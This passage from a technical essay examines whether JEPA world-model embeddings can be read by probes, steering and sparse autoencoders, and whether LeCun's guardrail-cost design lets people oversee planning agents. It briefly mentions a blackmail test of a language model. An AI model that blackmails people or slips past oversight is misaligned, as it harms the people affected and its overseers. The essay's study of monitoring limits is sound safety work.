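Fu and colleagues ran linear probes on LeWorldModel and on their own LeWAM, which trains a policy alongside the world model. They also trained versions of both without SIGReg, the loss term that spreads embeddings evenly in every direction. The table gives the probes' R² on Push-T.

| Model | Block | Pusher | Upcoming actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
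| LeWAM without SIGReg | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| LeWorldModel without SIGReg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LeWorldModel collapsed without SIGReg, but LeWAM didn't, because learning to predict actions also forces its embeddings to vary. Without SIGReg, LeWAM's probe scores fell by at most 0.02, yet its planning success on Push-T fell by 25.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues think SIGReg makes the distance to the goal more sensitive to changes in the block. If so, the model without it has the same problem of scale as in the cracked cup example. They retrained the model without SIGReg, so other differences may have contributed, but someone who saw only the probe scores would have expected both versions to plan about equally well.

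*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. When most of the image stays still, a model can predict embeddings well even if its encoder leaves out the pusher and the objects. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the model to predict an action from the embeddings before and after it, restored both probe results and planning in a small model, but only probe results in larger encoders.

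This failure is more likely with real recordings because the scene changes from one recording to the next. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Droid, differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 28% in a simulated cube task with a fixed scene. Without an inverse-dynamics loss, the embeddings retained information about the background but not the robot arm, and the model's plans were no better than not moving.

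The same team used nonlinear probes to test what each level of H-JEPA retains. One simulated world had four rooms, an agent, and a distractor that drifted smoothly but sometimes teleported at random. The probes could recover the agent's position at all four levels, but the distractor's position became harder to recover at higher levels. Higher levels predict further ahead, so a teleport is more likely to occur within the predicted span, which makes the distractor's current position less useful for the prediction. In the two manipulation tasks, where everything moves at more similar speeds, the upper levels discarded little information. The probe experiments did not test whether editing an embedding changes the plan.

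### Physics in V-JEPA 2's encoder

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough study of what a JEPA encodes. It probes every layer of the frozen encoder in three sizes of V-JEPA 2. For comparison, it includes VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. The study covers only encoders, so it doesn't show what V-JEPA 2-AC's action-conditioned predictor does with the information, or how that information affects a plan.

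One dataset, IntPhys, pairs clips of possible events with clips of impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, a cube turning into a cone, or an object abruptly reversing its path. The clips in a pair diverge at a single frame, which stops a probe from telling them apart by colour or texture. The team also rendered 392 videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, and 280 of a ball accelerating.

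In V-JEPA 2's early layers, linear probes did little better than chance (about 50%) at telling possible clips from impossible ones. About a third of the way through the encoder, their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. The jump came at about the same relative depth in all three model sizes and for all three kinds of impossible event. It also appeared in the largest VideoMAE-v2, so it isn't unique to models that predict embeddings. Accuracy jumped similarly for detecting shuffled frames, but not for counting objects or classifying photographs.

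Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the encoder and declined toward the output. This is inconvenient for planning because a predictor normally receives the encoder's final output. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer and tested whether its prediction errors rose for impossible events. The middle layers gave the best results, but even the first layer did surprisingly well, presumably because the predictor learned the physics itself. So a later network might recover a quantity from an embedding even when a linear probe can't.

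Probes could read speed and the size of an acceleration from the early layers, but they could read direction reliably only from the jump onward. Before the jump, information about direction was spread across the image, with too little in any single patch to recover it. After the jump, one patch was enough, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half. In videos with several objects, the jump came at the same depth, but the probes explained at most about a third of the variation in velocity. Probes may therefore work less well in cluttered scenes than the single-ball results suggest.

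### Dozens of dimensions for one direction

To measure how widely the encoder spreads a quantity, the team trained a linear probe, removed everything it used from the vectors, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until the probes failed. If the encoder stored direction in one place, the second probe would have failed. Instead, the probes used roughly 40 to 50 independent features for direction just after the jump and up to 80 near the output. They used about 20 to judge possibility.

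This makes direction hard to edit. In a steering experiment, the team altered layer 8 vectors for balls moving in eight directions so that every ball should appear to move at 90°. They built the edit from one set of videos, applied it to a second set, and then estimated the direction with a separate probe trained only on the second set.

| Probes used to make the edit | Average distance from the target |
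|---|---|
| None | 82.9° |
| 1 to 5 | More than 50° |
| 20 | 11.9° |

Each probe covers two dimensions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, so the successful edit changed 40 dimensions. By contrast, changing a single direction in a language model can sometimes control behaviour as complex as refusing a request.

The team describes the steering as causal, but that seems too strong because the second probe read the edited vectors at the same layer, so the test did not involve the encoder's later layers. The experiment shows that many features together encode the direction, but not whether the model uses them. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does run the later layers. It adds a vector for "physically impossible" to VideoMAE's middle layers and checks whether later physics-related predictions change. VideoMAE's encoder produces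 neither video nor actions, so the effect still has to be measured in a representation.

Joseph and colleagues also compared the features for direction with those for judging whether an event is possible, and found that the two sets were nearly at right angles. At layer 8 the direction features took up 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so by chance they should capture about 13.3% of any other set. The measured overlap was 12.9%. The team took this as evidence that the encoder doesn't work like a physics engine, which would compute direction once and reuse it. The comparison is a weak test of reuse, though, because noticing that an object has vanished or changed shape doesn't require knowing its direction of motion.

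Their attention experiment is a better causal test. Attention lets each patch of video take in information from other patches. Around the jump, some parts of the network begin to concentrate on patches close together in space and time. The experiment blocked attention between nearby patches in those layers only, let the rest of the encoder run, and tested the probes again.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photograph classification |
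|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Judgements of direction and physical possibility both depend on local attention, while recognising photographs hardly does. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two judgements share a mechanism. But blocking three time steps reduced judgements of possibility almost to chance and left those of direction mostly intact. The combined block nearly wiped out judgements of direction and left those of possibility well above chance. The two may share some of the mechanism, but probably not all of it.

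### Why a JEPA has no list of words to search

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens let an overseer search tens of thousands of candidate concepts, the language model's whole vocabulary, without choosing any in advance. That is how words like "fake" could turn up in the blackmail test.

A JEPA embedding has no such list. An engineer has to think of a concept first, such as a knife, then gather examples with and without it and train a probe to test whether the embedding represents it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that robot policies have the same problem. These policies output movements, so the logit lens has no words to rank.

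One reply is that physical quantities can be measured, so labels for them are easy to get. The Droid dataset includes seven measurements of the gripper for every frame, enough to train probes for its position and orientation without anyone labelling a clip. A simulator can supply the exact position and speed of every object. No instrument measures whether a language model intends to mislead someone, and Ferreira and colleagues had to run their models with and without a hint to label which answers depended on it.

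This reply works for hazards that depend only on distance, speed or force, but less well when it matters that a pan is hot, a vase is fragile or a toy belongs to somebody. Cameras rarely record such things, and a simulator includes them only if its designers added them. The contrast with language models is also less sharp than it first appears, because labels are easy to get for continuous thoughts about arithmetic too. Carmen's subtotals, for example, can be calculated exactly.

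An engineer could use a large collection of real frames as a crude vocabulary by encoding them and retrieving the ones closest to each predicted embedding. Unlike a decoder, this method can't invent an object, because it only returns real frames. It would still mislead if the closest frame differed from the prediction in a way that barely affected the distance between their embeddings.

### Learning a dictionary instead

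Another way to work without a list is to let an algorithm find recurring patterns, then work out what each one means. Liu (2026) did this in *Probing the Latent World* with eight symbols, each represented by a learned reference vector. Without using labels, Liu's software assigned each vector from a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder to the symbol with the nearest reference vector. Liu then compared how often each symbol appeared in pairs of action categories chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or movement timing.

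The symbol frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons, but one symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category. Liu compares that with the three bits that eight symbols could carry, but there are only two categories, so one bit is enough to identify the right one. If both categories were equally common and mistakes equally likely in each, someone could guess correctly about 70% of the time with 0.117 bits and about 61% with 0.036 bits.

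Liu suggests that the overlap reflects physical structure common to all the actions, but the overlap could equally mean that eight symbols are too few. The categories differ in more than the intended property, so some of the signal may come from backgrounds or objects. Liu does not claim that the symbols have a known meaning or that the encoder uses them.

A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary. It turns a vector x into a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the few that remain:

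f = TopK(ReLU(A(x − b) + c)), x̂ = Df + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the largest k values. Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the constants b and c to make x̂ close to x. Because each vector must be built from a few features, researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. They look at the clips that activate a feature most to find out what it stands for.

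*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two encoders, VideoMAE and the image model DINOv2, but not to a JEPA. The autoencoders converted each vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which 64 were active. One feature responded to flat surfaces, and another to a hand pushing something off a table.

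The features were unstable from frame to frame. The correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames averaged 0.277, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's original vectors, because a small change in the image can alter which 64 features are kept. A feature for a pushing hand might appear in one frame, vanish in the next and return two frames later. Rewarding stable features raised the correlation to as much as 0.462 but made the reconstructions less accurate. Even with settings that favoured reconstruction, the features explained only 31% to 42% of the variation in the vectors.

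Dokme and Vishwanath also found that a common interpretability score, which measures how similar a feature's top clips are to one another, depends on which model is used to measure similarity. VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 about 0.35 using their own vectors, but both scored about 0.68 using a separate model.

A small reconstruction error can make a robot policy fail. Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, and replaced the policies' internal vectors with the reconstructions. In one layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.8% of the variation, yet the success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.2%. In π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% in every layer tested. The features had no words attached, so the team named them after the events in the robot's movement that they matched, such as closing the gripper. Suppressing individual event-related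 features in OpenVLA reduced its success rate, so some of them affect behaviour.

*LpWM* (2026) builds the dictionary into a JEPA during training by making most numbers in each embedding zero. The set of nonzero numbers tends to indicate the kind of motion under way, and their sizes indicate the state within that motion. The planner uses the sparse embedding directly, so no separate reconstruction is needed, but a person still has to work out what each number represents.

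### Has anyone changed a plan by editing an embedding?

No published experiment appears to have edited a JEPA planner's predictions and changed its action in the intended way, but researchers have run similar experiments on other systems. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes work on the chess program Leela, in which probes could read the best move several turns ahead. Replacing the relevant activations with ones from another position showed that, on some boards, Leela's choice of move depended on that information.

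*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) applies the approach to three video-generation models. The researchers took cases in which a ball rolled left, pushed the model's activations along the direction that a probe associated with rolling right, and counted how often the ball reversed. The edit worked in all three models.

The closest result in a model of dynamics comes from *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which studied a small recurrent network that predicts collisions between two objects. The network isn't a JEPA and has no planner. An edit confined to four dimensions of its hidden state could change an object's velocity, and the rollout then continued along the new path. The researchers had to fit those dimensions separately for each trained copy.

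Work on JEPAs comes close in other ways. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Anything*, divide the embedding into separate factors, each with its own predictor. In a simulated walking task, they intervene on those factors and measure the effect on rollout error and on the reward the planner earns. This can show that planning depends on a factor, but an intervention can damage a planner more easily than it can redirect it. *Do-JEPA* (2026) builds on the premise that interventions can identify causal variables where observation alone can't, but it doesn't try to recover those variables from pixels. Zhang and colleagues changed which level's embedding H-JEPA used to measure distance. This altered its success but didn't test any particular quantity.

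Zoabi, Ali and Wolf (2026), in *Hamiltonian JEPA*, examined the planner's cost directly, in a model unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' H-JEPA. They found that it ranks plans partly along directions that their probes for physical variables don't cover. An engineer can check for this with arithmetic when the cost is a squared distance, because such a cost splits into two parts:

‖ẑ − z_g‖² = ‖Qᵀ(ẑ − z_g)‖² + ‖(I − QQᵀ)(ẑ − z_g)‖²

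Here ẑ is the predicted embedding, z_g is the goal embedding, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions the probes use. Suppose one plan has a cost of 1 in those directions and 5 in the rest, while another has a cost of 3 in those directions and 1 in the rest. The first plan is closer to the goal in the probed directions, but the planner picks the second because its total cost is 4 instead of 6. Even perfectly accurate probes could therefore give the wrong explanation of the choice.

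V-JEPA 2-AC would be fairly simple to test directly, because its goals are photographs. An engineer could edit the goal embedding so that a probe's estimate of the gripper's position shifted 5 cm to the left, then see which movement the planner chose. To get the correct movement for comparison, the engineer could move the real gripper 5 cm left, photograph it, and use that photograph as the goal. If both goals led to the same movement, the probe would have found something the planner uses. The edit might have to change dozens of dimensions at once, as it did for direction in the encoder, and a poor edit could produce an embedding that matches no real scene.

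## When do the embeddings match the real variables of the world?

A probe can show that one trained model encodes the position of a cup. It would be more useful to know in advance that training must produce an embedding that matches the real variables of a scene. Several papers from 2026 prove results of this kind for simplified worlds. Their proofs need strong assumptions, because accurate prediction alone doesn't determine what each number in an embedding represents.

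### Two perfect models with different numbers

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, a cup's position c and a knife's position k, and the predictor forecasts both perfectly. Now replace the encoder with one that outputs

u = (c + k)/√2, v = (c − k)/√2

A new predictor can convert u and v back to c and k, forecast those as before, and convert the result to u and v. Its forecasts are also perfect, so the training loss can't distinguish between the two models. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if an encoder E and a predictor P have zero loss, then so do the encoder A·E(x) and the predictor A·P(A⁻¹z), for any invertible matrix A.

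If the predictor is imperfect, the change of coordinates can alter the loss, but only as much as A stretches or shrinks the prediction errors. Shrinking every embedding tenfold would cut a squared-error loss a hundredfold without improving anything, which is one reason JEPAs need protection against collapse. A rotation doesn't change the size of the errors, so it leaves a squared-error loss unchanged. The change from c and k to u and v is a rotation, if we count mirror reflections as rotations. If the predictor is flexible enough, the same argument works for reversible changes that bend the coordinates.

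Someone who reads u alone can't tell whether the cup or the knife has moved, because moving either by 10 cm changes u by about 7 cm. A retrained model may mix the variables differently, so an old probe for the knife could give a plausible but wrong number. An engineer can repair the probe by running the same frames through the old and new models, fitting a linear map between their embeddings, and using the map to convert the probe's weights.

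Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted such a map between two JEPAs trained separately on photographs of toys, taken from angles 160° apart. It accounted for 89% of the variation in the second model's embeddings. MoCo v3, a non-JEPA training method, reached 99% on the same photographs, so such agreement isn't unique to JEPAs. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either matches the world, since both could leave out the knife.

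When the team moved a probe from one model to another, it was 51.7% accurate with its weights converted and 49.6% accurate without. If the models' coordinates had been unrelated, the unconverted probe should have done little better than guessing. Either the coordinates were already similar, or neither version of the probe worked well.

### A world where only a rotation remains unknown

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) describes a simplified world in which training can recover the real variables up to a rotation. This is a strong form of linear identifiability, which means that the embeddings equal the true variables up to a linear map.

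Their world has N hidden variables, which together make up its state z. Each variable is independent of the others and follows a standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Between one frame and the next, the state changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's old and new values. An unknown process turns each state into an image. It can be very complicated as long as the encoder is able to undo it.

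LeJEPA is a training method that uses SIGReg, the penalty that also prevents collapse in LeWorldModel. If h(z) is the embedding of the image that state z produces, LeJEPA minimises the average of

‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

while SIGReg keeps the embeddings in a standard bell-curve distribution. There is no predictor, so training simply pulls the embeddings of successive frames together. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches the minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

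The bell-curve constraint alone would not ensure that the embeddings match the real variables. An encoder could take a round cloud of points and rotate each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The cloud would look the same, but every straight line through the centre would become a spiral. Pulling the embeddings of successive frames together penalises any bending, so it rules out such an encoder.

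To see why, note that once each number in the embedding has a variance of 1, minimising the loss means making its values in successive frames as strongly correlated as possible. In this world, a linear feature such as z has correlation ρ between frames, a quadratic feature such as z² − 1 has ρ², and a cubic one has ρ³. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a feature gets 80% of its variance from a linear part and 20% from a quadratic part. Its correlation is

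0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882

A purely linear feature would reach 0.9, so the bend raises the feature's contribution to the loss from 0.2 to 0.236. Training can lower the loss by removing the bend.

Training cannot remove the rotation, because a round Gaussian distribution stays the same when rotated. In this world, encoding u and v would give exactly the same loss as encoding c and k.

### How much depends on the assumptions

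Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables give the linear guarantee. With other distributions, the most predictable feature of a single variable generally still rises whenever the variable does, but equal increases in the variable don't always produce equal increases in the feature.

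Proponents argue that many useful quantities combine lots of small influences and so tend towards a bell curve, though they describe this as an argument and not as evidence. The argument seems weak for a robot's surroundings, because a drawer stops at both ends and a gripper is either holding a cup or not.

The variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose a cup's position has a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.99 and a hand's position has one of 0.95. A quadratic feature of the cup's position has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, which is still higher than the hand's. An encoder with room for two numbers would therefore use both on the cup and leave out the hand. This kind of substitution occurred in simulations where the variables changed at different speeds.

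In a further test with eight true variables, an encoder with fewer than eight outputs kept as many dimensions of the state as it had outputs and mostly lost the rest. Nobody yet knows what determines which dimensions it keeps. A kitchen presumably has far more variables than an engineer would list, so an encoder could lose an important one, such as the position of the hand.

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues prove a bound for encoders that come close:

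average ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is how far the loss is above its minimum, and ε is how far the embeddings' variances and correlations are from their targets. For ten variables with ρ = 0.9, the minimum loss is 2. If an encoder reaches 2.018 and ε is zero, then D is 0.018 / 0.18 = 0.1 and the error is at most 0.11. That is about 1% of the ten variables' total variance, which is 10. But the bound allows the whole error to fall on one variable, where it would be 11% of that variable's variance. An engineer needs to know ρ to calculate δ, and ρ is easy to get in a simulation but much harder to get from real recordings.

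### Simulated variables and a two-jointed arm

The theory works well in simulations that meet its assumptions. Klindt and colleagues generated Gaussian variables, scrambled them with a neural network, and trained encoders to recover them. With up to 2,048 variables, a linear readout of the embeddings had an R² above 0.999. At 4,096 it fell to 0.66, but training on larger batches brought it back to 0.999. The encoder had a structure suited to undoing that particular scrambling, so these results are better evidence for the theorem than for what an ordinary image encoder would learn.

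A more demanding experiment used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The team trained the same kind of encoder on two sets of image pairs. The first set used joint angles drawn from the Gaussian process in the theorem, and the second used frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm.

The first R² score in the table measures how well the two joint angles predict the embedding, and the others measure how well the embedding predicts the angles. A negative score means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

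| Training pairs | Angles → embedding | Embedding → first joint | Embedding → second joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 for both joints together | 0.95 for both joints together |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

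With the policy's data, the angles never accounted for more than about half of the variation in the embedding, yet a probe could often read each joint fairly well. An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose both joints always turned by the same amount, equally often in each direction, and the embedding contained only that angle and its square. A linear probe could read both joints perfectly from the angle. But no linear function of the angles could predict the square, so the score for predicting the embedding from the angles would average only 0.5.

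Even when a probe scores well, the embedding can therefore contain a lot of information that the probe doesn't explain but that still counts towards a planner's distance to the goal.

The policy's data broke several assumptions. The angles weren't Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and angles wrapped around at their limits. The difference in speed doesn't seem to fully explain the poor match between the embeddings and the joint angles. At 64 frames apart, the correlation was 0.915 for the slower joint and 0.863 for the faster one. A quadratic feature of the slower joint would have a correlation of only 0.915², or 0.837, so the embedding should have encoded the faster joint instead.

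Both encoders received images of the same arm from the same renderer, so whether an embedding matches the real variables can depend heavily on how the data was collected. Klindt and colleagues suggest training on exploration that resembles a random walk. That is easy for a simulated arm in empty space, but a real arm moving at random would seldom pick anything up and might break things.

Nobody has a complete list of the true variables behind natural photographs, so the team tested whether linear probes could read nine labelled properties of each photograph. The probes averaged 67.7% accuracy on a LeJEPA encoder and 58.9% on DINO, an encoder trained on the same images with a different method. This suggests that LeJEPA makes such properties easier to read than DINO does, but the test can't show whether LeJEPA recovers all the true variables.

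### Which costs are safe to use after a rotation

A planner can sometimes use the embeddings without undoing the rotation. Klindt and colleagues prove that if h(z) = Qz and rotating the states doesn't change the cost, planning with embeddings gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. The planner also needs a correct model of what each action does, which the theorem assumes it has.

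Straight-line distance to a goal qualifies, as long as the same encoder embeds the goal, but the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses does not. Suppose plan A would leave a cup 3 cm past its goal and a knife exactly at its goal, while plan B would leave each 1.8 cm past its goal. Plan B is closer by straight-line distance (about 2.5 cm versus 3 cm), but plan A is closer by L1 distance (3 cm versus 3.6 cm).

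| Plan | Straight-line distance, either coordinates | L1 distance using c and k | L1 distance using u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| B | 2.55 | 3.60 | 2.55 |

A planner using straight-line distance would choose plan B in both coordinate systems. With L1 distance, the planner would choose A if the encoder output c and k, and B if it output u and v. So even if training had recovered the variables up to a rotation, V-JEPA 2-AC's choice could depend on which rotation training produced.

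To test the theorem on Reacher, Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between start and goal embeddings, then found the joint angles that best matched each point on those lines. Across 30 start-goal pairs, paths from the encoder trained on Gaussian data were statistically indistinguishable from straight paths between the true joint angles. Paths from the encoder trained on the policy's data were longer. The experiment tested the geometry of the embeddings but did not test using a predictor to plan the arm's movements.

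A limit on one named variable doesn't qualify. If an engineer limits v to keep the knife still, the limit applies to the difference between the cup's position and the knife's, so the planner could move both together without penalty. Klindt and colleagues include costs that weight particular embedding numbers among those that work, because each corresponds to some cost on the true variables. That is mathematically correct, but in this example the corresponding cost doesn't keep the knife still.

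Labelled data solves this problem. If somebody measures the knife's position in enough frames, an engineer can work out that k = (u − v)/√2 and put the limit on that combination. LeWorldModel uses embeddings of 192 numbers, so if the guarantee held exactly, about 192 suitably varied labelled frames would be enough to determine the combination for one variable. Noise would increase the number of frames needed.

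*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) gives a way to find the rotation without labels. Moving a cup changes some pixels and moving a knife changes others, so changing a number that mixes their positions affects both sets. DSReg estimates how each observed value responds to each number in the embedding, then looks for the rotation that leaves the fewest and weakest connections between them. The proof requires that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed values. One set may contain another, so a lamp that brightens the whole image is allowed.

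On encoders trained from images, DSReg matched a rotation fitted with labels. The tests used simulated or rendered scenes and no physical robot. The condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because each variable's set includes every value it can ever affect. If a cup and a knife could each be anywhere on a table, both might affect the same pixels. The practical version of DSReg also uses the strength of each connection, which may help it separate the two.

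Even when DSReg succeeds, the order and signs of the variables remain unknown. Someone still has to find out which number in the embedding represents the knife, but that should take far fewer labels than fitting a whole rotation.

### What actions can reveal

A planner also needs to know how each action changes the state. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add actions to the Gaussian world and prove that training can recover both the variables and the effects of actions, again up to a rotation. Their proof assumes that actions have linear effects and that the recorded actions vary when the state is the same. *MA-JEPA* (2026) extends the Gaussian result to several agents acting at once, with actions that don't depend on the state.

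If a person always approaches a cup from the right, recordings contain little information about approaching from the left, but a planner's search tries many actions that nobody recorded. Zhang, Guan and colleagues construct an example in which a predictor has an average squared error of δ on recorded actions and δ/σ² on a wider range of actions, where σ² is the share of the variation in actions that the state doesn't determine. If σ is 0.1, an error of 0.001 on recorded actions corresponds to an error of 0.1 on the wider range. The example isn't typical, but their simulations showed the same pattern, and planning improved as the recorded actions became more varied.

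Actions can also help separate variables that prediction alone would leave mixed. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies a model whose predictor is trained to give high probability to the next embedding, and whose encoder is trained to spread its embeddings widely. It proves that if each variable in the world has its own cause-and-effect rule, and actions change those rules in enough different ways, then each number in the embedding must depend on exactly one true variable. The number may still be a stretched or bent version of that variable.

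For d variables, the proof needs at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different actions, or 15 for seven variables. When the noise is Gaussian, the actions must change both the expected value and the uncertainty of each variable's next value. A robot's actions might do this if fast movements had less predictable results than slow ones.

Liu, Huang and Shi built a model called A-JEPA on this basis. They matched each embedding number with a true variable and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 would mean a perfect one-to-one match. In simulation, A-JEPA's score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. The model was less successful at finding which variables influenced which. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented links, was about 0.70 at best.

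In one simulated task from the same paper, a nonlinear readout of PLDM's embeddings recovered the state with an R² of 0.989, while the one-to-one score was only 0.485. The embeddings contained almost all the information about the state, but it was mixed across dimensions, so someone reading one number at a time would often have misunderstood the state.

A-JEPA's predictions were also accurate on two kinds of robot that weren't in its training data, with an R² above 0.90 after 20 steps. But each model predicted its own embeddings, which is easier when those embeddings leave out details that are hard to predict.

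### How much of this applies to V-JEPA 2-AC?

V-JEPA 2-AC falls outside all of these guarantees.

| What one or more of the proofs assume | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|
| Training gives the embeddings a bell-curve distribution | Training has no such constraint |
| The encoder learns from data that includes actions | The encoder is frozen before actions come in |
| An image reveals the whole state | One camera, so objects can hide each other |
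| The embedding has as many numbers as the world has variables | 360,448 numbers per frame |
| Recorded actions vary widely in the same situation | People steered the arm, often towards a goal |

The second row matters most for the causal result. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder is frozen before the model learns about actions, so that learning can't make the encoder separate the cup from the knife. Zhang, Guan and colleagues say that existing results don't establish whether controlled world models such as V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel recover both the state and the effects of actions.

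V-JEPA 2-AC's embeddings may still match real variables. Linear probes can read direction and speed from V-JEPA 2's encoder, but engineers have to check each variable separately and can't assume that a match will hold in a new kitchen.

LeWorldModel comes closer, since it uses SIGReg and trains its encoder and predictor together. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a predictor to LeJEPA hardly changed how well it recovered eight simulated variables, with an R² of 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a nonlinear one. They have not proved that recovery holds with a nonlinear predictor, because a flexible predictor could compensate for an encoder that nonlinearly distorts the variables.

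*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much worse a JEPA's plan can be than the best plan. The limit depends on the model's training error and grows in proportion to the number of steps. The theory uses a different safeguard against collapse from V-JEPA 2-AC's, so it doesn't cover that model directly either. It also doesn't show whether people can read the embeddings, since a planner could reliably reach its goals with coordinates that nobody understands.

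### Is there anything similar for continuous thoughts?

None of the studies of continuous thoughts described earlier includes a comparable theorem. The JEPA proofs would be hard to adapt because they require the same variables to persist from frame to frame, and a loss that compares one embedding with another. In Carmen's problem, each step produces a new subtotal, and the model could just as well have started with the sudokus. Coconut's training has no loss that compares one thought with another, so it doesn't specify what form the thoughts should take.

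Language models have one advantage here, because their word labels still work after a rotation that would make a JEPA's old probes useless. If somebody rotated all of a language model's last hidden states, they could keep its word scores the same by rotating the output matrix W to match. Each row of W would still belong to the same word, so the logit lens would give the same reading as before. This doesn't guarantee that a continuous thought will be readable.

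## Do explicit goals and guardrail costs make up for predictions people cannot read?

People might not need to read an agent's predictions if they can control it through the cost it minimises. Much of LeCun's case for the safety of objective-driven agents depends on this idea. In a 2024 lecture, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and concluded that guardrail objectives "can make them safe by construction". His wording was slightly weaker in *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, where he said that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints".

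### A rule that training cannot change

In LeCun's design, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

task cost(ŝ_T) + Σₜ guardrail cost(ŝₜ)

where ŝₜ is the predicted state after t steps and T is the last step. The task cost depends on how the plan ends, while the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way. A plan that puts a cup in the right place but swings the arm through somebody's face would therefore have a high total cost. In a hierarchical planner, each level has guardrails of its own. LeCun contrasts this with language models, which he considers uncontrollable because they produce one token after another and mimic behaviour from their training data.

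Such rules belong to the intrinsic cost, which engineers write by hand. LeCun's 2022 paper requires this cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023).

The fixed, hand-written cost covers only the period the planner looks ahead, and the critic, a trained network, has to forecast any later costs. Suppose a planner looks two seconds ahead and considers leaving a glass at the edge of a table. Nothing breaks within two seconds, so the hand-written cost is zero. Only the critic can add a cost for the likely fall, and it probably won't unless its training included something similar.

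A fixed rule also works only if its inputs keep the same meaning. As the previous section explained, retraining an encoder can mix its variables differently without changing its loss. An unchanged guardrail written for the old embedding could then measure something else.

The design still has open problems. LeCun's 2024 list includes how to learn cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is uncertain. He compares writing objectives for machines to making laws, and expects people to get the objectives right through trial and error in sandboxed systems.

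### Is such an agent easier to interpret?

In July 2022, soon after LeCun's paper came out, Ivan Vendrov argued on an AI safety forum that interpretability would become much easier with LeCun's design. His post, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, points out that the agent plans explicitly, using a world model whose only job is prediction. If people can understand the model's hidden states, they can see what the agent is about to do and block any plan that would lead to catastrophe. Vendrov thought people could learn to understand these states by studying the network's internal circuits.

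Commenters mostly attacked that condition. One pointed out that the world model would still be "a big old pile of vectors", and that people might not know what the cost function meant in the model's own terms. They also asked which guardrail terms could make the agent safe, since humans are complicated and hard to pick out in a world model that may keep changing. Another commenter was gloomier than Vendrov, saying that interpreting this kind of agent might be nearly impossible but that other kinds would be worse.

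A reply defended the original claim by comparing the design with a policy network trained by reinforcement learning. With an explicit planner, each action has a clear causal explanation, which is that the agent predicted the action would lead to a low-cost result. The reply conceded that the predicted state might still be hard to decode.

That seems right but incomplete, because the explanation ends in a number, which is useful only if people know what it measures.

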